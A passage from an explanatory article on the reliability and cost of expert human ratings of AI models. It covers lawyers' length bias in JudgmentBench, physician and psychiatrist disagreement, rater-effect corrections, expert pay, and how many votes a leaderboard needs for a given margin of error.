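The correction can reverse at most about one vote in 16 in the data with complete scores, because the contradiction rates for harmlessness and accuracy add up to 6.1 percent. When both answers are equally dangerous, the more appealing one still wins. The correction also does not solve the problem of different questions, which Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge by calling the new ranking dependent on context.

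### Lawyers who did better without a rubric

In another experiment, lawyers were much better at telling good work from weaker work when they chose between two documents. Scoring stated criteria may therefore not always be the best method for experts, even though the MOOVE results seem to favor it.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, supplied the tasks and rubrics, and Snorkel AI, a data company, supplied 40 of the lawyers. Both companies have a co-author on the paper. Harvey uses rubrics in its own testing, so a result that makes its rubrics look poor does not serve its interests.

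To compare the two methods, Yang and colleagues needed documents of known quality, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
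|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlations overstate how well individual lawyers did, because each correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with the order produced by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. Individual lawyers picked the weaker document in a third of comparisons. Each pair of levels in a task received 17 preferences on average, and by Condorcet's theorem, 17 independent voters who are each right 66.9 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 93 percent of the time.

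The rubrics did badly mainly because they often failed to distinguish better documents from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared two documents of different quality on a single criterion, both got the same number of points about 75 percent of the time. For example, two memos can get the same points for mentioning a deadline even though only one explains what happens if the client misses it. Harvey's rubrics may have been wrong for this purpose, and others might have done much better.

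Length was also a serious confound. The better document was longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so a lawyer could have got nearly every answer right by choosing the longer one. To test whether length affected the lawyers' judgments, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the new pairs. The excellent document won 70.3 percent of the original comparisons but only 43.7 percent of the new ones.

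They split the effect into a part associated with length (L) and a part due to everything else (Q):

- Before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- After: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length accounts for about 66 percent of the excellent document's original advantage over a coin toss. If both documents were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57 percent of the time. This is close to the 54.2 percent for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of documents. The calculation assumes that extra length helps both documents equally and that the rewriting changed only their length. Longer legal documents may also be better because they cover more exceptions, in which case the length effect isn't all bias.

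The speed of the comparisons is another reason for caution, because lawyers who take under two minutes to compare two legal documents are probably skimming them. GDPval's experts took over an hour. The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, also agreed least with the intended order. They picked the document meant to be better 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for lawyers with four to seven years in practice. The most experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or wanted something different from what the prompt called excellent.

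### Overall quality and rare errors

Yang and colleagues asked whether experts can recognise a document that is better in every way, and Elhassan and colleagues asked whether the preferred answer is also free of a particular kind of error. Preferences can be a good guide to which document is better in every way but a poor guide to whether an answer contains that kind of error.

In *JudgmentBench*, the excellent document was meant to be better on all six qualities, so a lawyer who noticed only one would usually still choose correctly. Real answers, like those about methotrexate, are more mixed. Yang and colleagues also tested documents that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and preferences again beat rubrics (58 percent to 45 percent). But the judge was GPT-5.4, so this doesn't show how lawyers would do.

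The intended levels are also a poor guide to errors, because a model told to write an excellent document can still make mistakes. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it deducted an average of 3.0 penalty points from the excellent documents and 1.9 from the intermediate ones. These penalties cover both invented facts and irrelevant material. The longer documents may have contained more mistakes simply because they had more content. In that case, a lawyer who chose the document intended to be weaker because it had fewer errors would have been counted as wrong.

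A preference ranking can hide rare errors even if experts catch every one. Suppose model A's answers are always clearer and more helpful than model B's, but 18 percent of A's answers are dangerous, while B's are always safe. If experts vote against every dangerous answer, A still wins 82 percent of the votes and leads B by 263 Elo points. The votes measure how often A gives the better answer, but not how bad its worst answers are.

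A rubric can reveal these errors if it has a criterion for them, but only if that criterion's score isn't averaged with the others. The simplest solution is to report the share of answers with a dangerous error separately from the overall ranking. Experts can provide the data for both by choosing the better answer and then marking any dangerous error in either one, much as the clinicians on MOOVE did. This takes longer, but it also catches cases where both answers are dangerous.

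Some tests go further and give no credit to an answer that contains one serious error. On a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support. Under such a rule, Model A would score zero on the methotrexate question however much useful advice it added. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which errors are serious.

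## How far experts agree and where they are biased

Experts can disagree about which errors are serious, and even about whether an answer contains one. The two experts who judged each MultiPref item gave different verdicts half the time. A developer who pays for expert judgments therefore needs to know how much a score depends on which expert gave it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two pharmacists each mark ten AI answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that seven are safe and one is unsafe. They disagree on the other two, each calling a different one safe. Their percentage agreement is 80 percent.

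That sounds high, but each pharmacist calls eight answers in ten safe, so they would often agree even if they guessed at that rate. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way for any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything lower. A common rule of thumb is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

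Now suppose the pharmacists score three of the answers from 1 to 5. The first gives them 3, 4 and 5, and the second gives them 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same score, yet they put the answers in the same order. The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives them partial credit for this:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance).

Here the three variances are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the pharmacists had compared the answers in pairs, they would have agreed every time, because the second pharmacist's stricter standard lowers both scores equally.

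Kappa and the ICC also depend on which answers people rate. If all the answers are about equally good, the variance between them is small, and the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are close together.

### Why physicians split on HealthBench

To check HealthBench's automated grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria, and 94 percent of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

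The physicians agreed on 77.5 percent of cases. They said yes 77 percent of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time. Corrected for this chance agreement, their kappa is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the yes-or-no labels by source. The physician's identity explained 2.4 percent and the criterion 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. They treat this remainder as disagreement specific to each case, but their model has no term for the case itself. The remainder therefore also includes real differences between replies, such as when both physicians mark yes for a reply that tells a patient to call an ambulance and no for one that does not.

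The split rate allows a rough correction. When two people judge each case, the variance within cases is half the split rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is about 0.18, so disagreement between physicians makes up about 62 percent of it. Subtracting the 2.4 percent for physicians' general leniency leaves about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points as disagreement over particular cases. The other 22 are differences that both physicians recognised.

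Unusual graders, medical field and specialty seem to explain little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was similar across medical fields, at 21 percent in family medicine and 24 percent in emergency medicine. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty were no more likely to agree, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had graded.

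Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to whether they left out relevant facts or raised a question that medicine can't yet answer. The split rates were:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
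| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. These odds are 2.55 times as high when information is missing (0.28/0.72) as when nothing is uncertain (0.132/0.868).

Physicians may judge the same reply differently when the question leaves out details about the patient. If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day but doesn't mention any other illness, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a patient with kidney disease. When the evidence on a treatment is inconclusive, however, both physicians can agree that a good reply should say so.

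Adding the missing facts might not halve the disagreement, because conversations that lack them may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asked the right question. The labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

### The psychiatrists' ratings

Agreement was poor in a smaller study of mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four AI models to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

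| Quality | Psychiatrist A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
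| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

All eight ICCs are below 0.30, and by the usual guidelines anything below 0.40 is poor. This may be partly because the answers were too similar, since most of the averages are close to 4. On a typical answer, the psychiatrists' scores were only about half a point from their joint average. But the gap between A and C on boundaries was 1.69 points, which is large on a five-point scale.

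Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although in their table the average deviation was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). The average for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was 0.461. The six individual answers with the most disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm.

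The psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews of about an hour. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. If it couldn't, A usually gave it a good score, even when it missed a chance to help.

B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B thought a safe answer could still fail by being "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".

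C emphasised cultural context, because advice that works in one community may be wrong in another. A chatbot also can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they can consult, and C wanted it to say plainly that it was an AI, not a professional. Few answers did this, and C gave 92 percent of the answers a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

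Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict between legitimate clinical philosophies that no rubric could settle. The interviews partly support that view, but the rubric added to the disagreement. A score of 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Asking separate questions about the disclaimer and the diagnosis might have removed much of the disagreement.

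The psychiatrists' alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues say that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. When psychiatrist A gave a 4, psychiatrist C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases, but C gave a 2 to nearly everything. This mostly reflects C's stricter standard and doesn't show that the two ranked the answers in opposite orders.

Jafari and colleagues also misread their harm scale. C gave the highest scores on both harm questions, and they conclude from this that C saw the most potential harm. But a 5 meant no harm, so C saw the least. C was strict about empathy and disclaimers but lenient about harm.

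### Why the two studies look so different

Comparing the 2.4 percent in the HealthBench analysis with the psychiatrists' ICCs exaggerates the difference in agreement. The 2.4 percent is the share of variance that comes from the raters, so lower is better, while the ICCs are the share that comes from the answers, so higher is better. A fairer comparison is between HealthBench's kappa of about 0.36 and the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27 for all ratings together. Both are low, although the two statistics come from different kinds of scale and different answers.

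The studies differ in how much raters' general standards mattered, probably in part because they asked raters different types of questions. A physician deciding whether a reply recommends emergency care has little room to apply a personal standard, while a psychiatrist rating empathy from 1 to 5 has to decide what counts as a 3. Several physicians had also validated HealthBench's 34 criteria in advance, which may have removed the most contested ones.

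Recruiting more raters gives a better estimate of how much two typical experts disagree, though it does not make them agree. One unusual psychiatrist out of three supplies a third of the ratings, while one unusual physician out of 186 has little effect. Three psychiatrists are too few to estimate disagreement in psychiatry as a whole, and all three had trained in the United States.

A third study suggests that clinicians can agree fairly well even about suicide if they have detailed criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, which determined a rating on each of five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal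 thoughts. Their alpha was 0.77.

A and C had disagreed about how to judge a chatbot that didn't mention being an AI. The form set the rating for that aspect in advance as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so the clinicians could agree on it without agreeing about how much disclaimers matter.

The clinicians still weren't unanimous in a quarter of the 450 assessments. In 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This may be partly because a single serious fault was enough for the worst rating, so a clinician who missed or excused it could give the best one.

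All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. They had trained together and received feedback between batches. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the company's rules consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might want different rules.

### What more raters can average out

Random error makes the same person give different scores to the same answer on different days. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 25 percent fell by a point and 37.5 percent rose by a point. They don't give the number of cases, which could be as few as eight based on these percentages. Similarly, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline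 abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

Adding raters averages out random error, but neither the HealthBench physicians nor the psychiatrists judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement was random.

**Leniency** is a tendency to give high scores. It was small on HealthBench and larger among the psychiatrists. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. Leniency does little harm if everyone rates every model, because a lenient rater raises all the models' scores. It can distort a ranking if lenient raters happen to rate one model and strict raters another.

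Statisticians can correct for this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used a method from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ.

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how reluctant the rater is to move up to that score. If one rater's severity is 1 higher than another's, the odds of the higher score are 2.7 times lower. The τ values help identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called central tendency, which makes good and bad answers look more alike.

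Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a Rasch model to correct 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries. Before the correction, T5 ranked above the other AI summarisers. Afterwards, two summarisers trained on human feedback ranked above T5. It isn't clear that the new order is better, because the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each summariser, which makes it hard to put the results on one scale. The raters also weren't specialists in a field.

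Correcting for rater leniency only works if different raters judge some of the same material. If one rater scores only one model and another rater scores only a different model, no formula can separate the rater's leniency from the model's quality. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem.

**Schools of thought** make experts value different things. The best evidence is the interviews with the psychiatrists, but there was only one person per outlook, so a shared school of thought is hard to tell from a personal habit. Experts' stated principles also don't fully match how they score. When Lin and colleagues tried to make a language model imitate individual experts, it was usually less accurate when given their criteria than when given only their backgrounds. The experts may rely on judgments they can't put into words, or may have described standards they adopted after the original scoring.

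Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement, and the result still depends on whom the developer recruits. Suppose one school would give an answer a 4 and the other a 2. A large panel's average will be close to 3 if half the raters come from each school, but close to 3.5 if three quarters come from the first.

**Taste in style** can also sway experts. Clinicians on MedArena favoured bold text, and lawyers in *JudgmentBench* favoured longer documents. A varied panel averages out tastes that differ from person to person, but not those that most raters share. Style may also affect how much experts agree. GPT-5's answers divided the psychiatrists most on boundaries, and Grok-4's divided them most on empathy. In practice sessions, Bentley and colleagues noticed that clinicians were less consistent when rating chatbots with longer, more complex replies.

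**Professional self-interest** is the hardest of these to test. A lawyer may not want AI to look good at legal work, and an expert whose income comes from an AI company may not want it to look bad. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their psychiatrists' ratings partly reflected prior views on whether AI should have a role in mental health care, but did not measure this effect. None of the other studies here compares raters who stand to gain or lose from AI with raters who don't.

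Hiding the author's identity helps reduce bias, but only if raters can't recognise AI writing by its style. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study came to prefer the AI's writing once further training of the model had removed its clichés. This suggests they weren't simply being loyal to fellow writers, although loyalty could have influenced their ratings while the AI's style was still easy to recognise. A researcher could test for self-interest by telling a random half of the raters which answers came from AI and comparing the two halves' scores. Recruiting more members of a profession won't remove the bias if most of them share an interest in the result.

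### Averaging, adjudicating or keeping the views apart

Averaging is the simplest way to handle disagreement. It reduces random error, gives every rater equal influence and produces a single score for a leaderboard. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC from 0.27 to 0.53.

Jafari and colleagues object that the average score may represent nobody's view. If psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. On the paper's rubric, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer and is a little too directive, which neither psychiatrist thought. A reward model trained on such averages would learn this compromise.

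The objection is weaker when the scores are only used to rank models. If A and C both score one model higher than another, that model will also have the higher average, whatever a 3 means. The objection is stronger when a developer uses the average as a safety threshold, because the threshold then depends on the mix of raters.

In adjudication, the raters discuss a disputed case or a senior expert decides it. This is a good way to correct plain mistakes. If one pharmacist hasn't noticed that the methotrexate answer says "daily", her colleague can settle the dispute by pointing it out, whereas averaging their two scores would keep half of her mistake.

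But an adjudicator's decision is also one expert's opinion. For *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians how urgently people with various symptoms needed care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. An independent emergency physician later reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and matched the original panel's median answer in only six. These cases were exceptionally hard, but they are the kind a developer would send to an adjudicator.

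Discussion can also create false agreement, for instance if junior raters defer to a senior colleague. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would have forced one of their psychiatrists to abandon a defensible philosophy. That may be true of the disagreements about disclaimers, but they didn't try adjudication, so they can't say how many of the other disagreements discussion would have resolved.

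The remaining option is to keep all the experts' views. Linzmayer and colleagues had five physicians rate each of 667 cases, and agreement among them, measured by alpha, was 0.545. The researchers separated the 450 cases with fairly good agreement (0.863) from the 217 ambiguous ones (0.041). For the ambiguous cases, they kept the physicians' votes instead of choosing a correct answer. If one physician says to see a doctor within weeks, two say within 48 hours and two say to go to the emergency department, they record 20, 40 and 40 percent.

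This helps a developer see where caution is needed and avoid penalising a model for agreeing with a reasonable minority. It also showed that AI models were overconfident. When Linzmayer and colleagues pooled repeated answers from three leading models, more than half of the answers agreed in 91 percent of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians reached similar agreement in only 8 percent.

A distribution of expert ratings preserves mistakes along with legitimate views, and with five raters, one careless vote makes up 20 percent of it. It also isn't clear that a model should reproduce the distribution. If one physician in five would tell a patient to stay at home, a model that gives that advice to a random fifth of such patients is no safer than one that always gives the same advice.

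Jafari and colleagues suggest asking raters to state their clinical outlook before they start, and reporting scores separately for each outlook. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The developers of a general chatbot can't do this so easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious. Jafari and colleagues also recommend sending the most disputed types of case to a person for review.

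When experts disagree because they are missing a fact, the model could sometimes ask the user for it. In one AcuityBench case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury. The reviewing physician chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home, but both agreed that the main question was whether the pupils had always been unequal. The patient might have been able to answer that with an old photograph.

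## What expert ratings cost and how many are needed

Using more experts averages out some of their disagreement but costs more. The total cost depends on the experts' hourly rate, how long each judgment takes, and how many judgments are needed. Detecting smaller differences between models takes more judgments.

### Hourly pay

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, claimed in January 2026 that it paid its experts an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor later listed the average as $111 on its website, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor advertised $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average for all AI trainers is $31 an hour in Mercor's own summary of salary data, so a physician costs roughly four to eight times as much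 as the average trainer.

Recruiters were advertising higher rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contract workers, offers up to $180 for cardiologists and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

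These are advertised rates, and companies that need recruits have a reason to quote the top of the range. Rates also differ widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey of open positions by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives median rates for medicine and nursing of $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible on 4 December 2026. The two companies may be hiring in different countries, or one may want specialists and the other nurses.

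Workers may be paid less than advertised. One told Bianet, for *Humans in the machine*, that a client had cut the time allowed for each task and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. A Texas lawsuit accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying workers, Infobae reports. Tighter time limits make each judgment cheaper, but a pharmacist who loses pay by taking longer has less reason to look up a dose.

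Developers also pay more than the experts receive, because recruiters keep a share. According to Dagens PS, the recruiter Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. On those figures, developers pay roughly $1.40 for every dollar an expert receives.

### The price of a leaderboard

Suppose a physician earns $150 an hour and the developer pays $210. The cost of the judging is then

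cost = number of judgments × minutes per judgment / 60 × $210.

Clinicians on MedArena took 2.5 minutes per vote on average. The average is a better guide to cost than the median, because the developer pays for the slow votes too, and a tenth of them took more than five and a half minutes. Each judgment then costs $8.75, and MedArena's 1,571 votes would cost about $13,700. (MedArena doesn't appear to pay its clinicians.)

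The same number of votes would cost $330,000 if each judgment took an hour, the minimum for GDPval's comparisons of finished work. The time per judgment therefore affects the total cost far more than whether a physician charges $110 or $250 an hour. Pairwise choices can take less time than rubrics, as they did for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. These sums exclude the cost of checking credentials, writing questions and running the site.

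### How precise 1,571 votes are

If two models are about equally good, each vote is like a coin toss, and the standard error of a win rate based on n votes is

standard error = sqrt(0.25/n).

The true win rate will usually lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, which is the 95 percent margin. Where the models are equal, the slope of the Elo formula is ln 10/1600, so one Elo point changes the win rate by about 0.00144. Multiplying the margin by about 695, the inverse of that slope, converts it to Elo points, so one percentage point of win rate is about 7 Elo points.

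Each vote on MedArena involves two of the 12 models, so the average model takes part in 1,571 × 2/12, or about 262, comparisons. Its margin is

1.96 × sqrt(0.25/262) × 695 ≈ 42 points.

This calculation assumes that the opponents are evenly matched and their strengths are known. When one model wins 90 percent of the time, a vote provides only 36 percent as much information about the gap between them as it would in an even contest (0.9 × 0.1/0.25). Still, 42 points is close to the margins Wu and colleagues published for MedArena, which are between 29 and 56 points for nine of the ten ranked models. The tenth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could be as much as 251 points lower or 151 higher, apparently because few clinicians saw its answers.

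The gap between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores contain errors. The margin of error for the gap is about 42 × √2, or 60 points, which is more than the 25 points between MedArena's top two models. The table shows how many votes a 12-model leaderboard would need for smaller margins, and what those votes would cost at $210 an hour.

| Margin on the gap between two models | Votes needed | Cost at 2.5 minutes each | Cost at one hour each |
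|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 1,571 | $13,700 | $330,000 |
| 25 points | 8,900 | $78,000 | $1.9 million |
| 7 points | 114,000 | $1.0 million | $24 million |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. These numbers are still too low for a reliable study, because a study whose margin equals the true gap has only a 50 percent chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many votes.

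A buyer who has narrowed the choice to two models can spend far less by having experts compare only those two, as a hospital could do with its physicians. A 25-point margin then takes 742 votes, at a cost of about $6,500. The 12-model leaderboard needs 8,900 votes because most of them concern the other ten models.

The public arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in November 2026, an average of about 43,000 comparisons per model. That many comparisons give a margin of error of 3.3 points. The votes are unevenly spread, however, and a new model with the minimum of 1,000 votes has a margin of about 22 points. Replacing all 9.2 million votes with physicians' votes would cost about $80 million at 2.5 minutes per vote.

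### Repeat voters and small specialties

The formula for the standard error assumes that every vote is independent. If one physician dislikes a model's style and votes against it twenty times, those votes provide less information than twenty physicians' votes would. The formula for judges who share mistakes also applies to repeated votes, and statisticians call its denominator the design effect:

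design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of votes per person, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same person. The effective sample size is the total number of votes divided by the design effect.

Suppose a developer wants 400 votes on two models and r is 0.1. These are the results for three ways of recruiting:

| Physicians | Votes each | Design effect | Effective votes | Margin on the gap |
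|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 34 points |
| 80 | 5 | 1.4 | 286 | 40 points |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 138 | 58 points |

Twenty physicians are much easier to recruit and vet than 400, so a developer might reasonably accept the wider margin of error. But a leaderboard that reports 400 votes without the number of voters will look more precise than it is.

On MedArena the average clinician cast fewer than five votes, spread over 12 models, so the loss of precision from repeat voting is probably small for most models. However, a chart of 305 clinicians shows that most voted only a few times while a few voted often. These frequent voters supply a large share of the data, which makes the design effect larger than the average suggests. Wu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling the data, but they don't specify whether they resampled votes or clinicians.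 Resampling clinicians would have accounted for repeat voting.

Dividing the votes by specialty widens the margins much more. If MedArena's votes were split in the same proportions as its questions, the average model would have these margins:

| Specialty | Share of questions | Comparisons per model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | 35% | 92 | 71 points |
| Neurology and neuropsychiatry | 10% | 26 | 133 points |
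| Cardiology | 7% | 18 | 159 points |
| Radiology and pathology | 5% | 13 | 188 points |

In neurology, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first by winning 8 of 13 comparisons. The 95 percent interval for its true win rate runs from about 36 to 82 percent, so it may well lose more often than it wins. Picking the model with the highest win rate also favours models that got lucky, especially in samples this small. To get a 42-point margin in each of six equally popular specialties, a medical site would need six times as many votes, or about 9,400.

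### More questions or more raters per question

A developer who can afford 600 judgments could have one expert judge each of 600 questions, or three experts judge each of 200. For comparing models, more questions are usually better. Let V be how much the gap between two models varies from question to question, and D how much experts vary on the same question. With q questions and k raters for each, the variance of the average result is

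variance = (V + D/k)/q.

If V and D are both 1, the variance for 600 judgments is 2/600, or 0.0033, with one rater per question and 1.33/200, or 0.0067, with three. Using three raters per question therefore makes the margin of error 41 percent wider. Extra raters per question reduce only the D part of the variance, while extra questions reduce both parts. Either plan needs enough different raters, because adding questions doesn't average out one rater's personal taste.

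The advantage shrinks when questions are expensive. The best number of raters per question is then

k = sqrt((D/V) × (cost of one question / cost of one judgment)).

Arena visitors supply questions for free, so one vote per question is best. A GDPval task takes roughly seven times as long as a comparison. If it also costs seven times as much and D equals V, the best number of graders per task is √7, or about 2.6, close to the three that GDPval used.

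Several raters per question are necessary when the individual verdicts matter, as they do for training data or an answer key. A developer also needs some questions with several raters to measure how far the experts agree, but this shared set can be small. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check whether an automated grader can replace human raters. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the grader agrees better with the others. At $8.75 per judgment, having three physicians label 100 items would cost about $2,600. The developer could spend the rest of the budget on questions with one rater each.

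### When two votes decide first place

Even in a ranking based on many votes, removing a few can change which model comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would do this. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order changed. Their method can miss a smaller set, but the refit confirms every change they report.

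| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Crowd | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Automated grader | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Crowd | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Crowd | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Automated grader | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it past another version of GPT-4 into first place. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal, so a careless vote or an unusual taste can have a large effect when the leaders are nearly tied.

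This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. A reader who treated the two versions of GPT-4 as tied would not have been misled. But if a company advertises first place based on such a lead, the claim means very little.

Huang and colleagues think that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. Their data can't separate the effects of the two, and the experts may have contributed little, since MT-Bench was still far more robust than any of the crowd arenas when an automated grader replaced them. MT-Bench also had only six models, and GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 may have been larger than the leads at the top of the arenas. That would matter because Huang and colleagues found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores.

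A few votes could also change the ranking on an expert leaderboard with close scores. On MedArena, changing one vote from a win to a loss lowers a model's win rate by 1/262 and its score by about 2.7 Elo points. Roughly ten such changes, out of 1,571 votes, would erase the leader's 25-point lead, and one clinician could cast that many votes.

### Correcting cheap judgments with a few expert ones

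An automated grader can judge thousands of answers for little money, but it may favour the wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small number of expert judgments to correct the grader's bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to comparisons of machine translation systems, and the same formula works for win rates:

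estimate = λ × G + (E − λ × g).

G is the grader's average verdict on a large set of pairs that no expert has seen. E is the experts' average on a smaller set, and g is the grader's average on that same smaller set. The weight λ sets how much the formula relies on the grader. If λ is 0, the formula uses only the experts' verdicts. If λ is 1, it takes G and adds the average difference between the experts and the grader on the smaller set.

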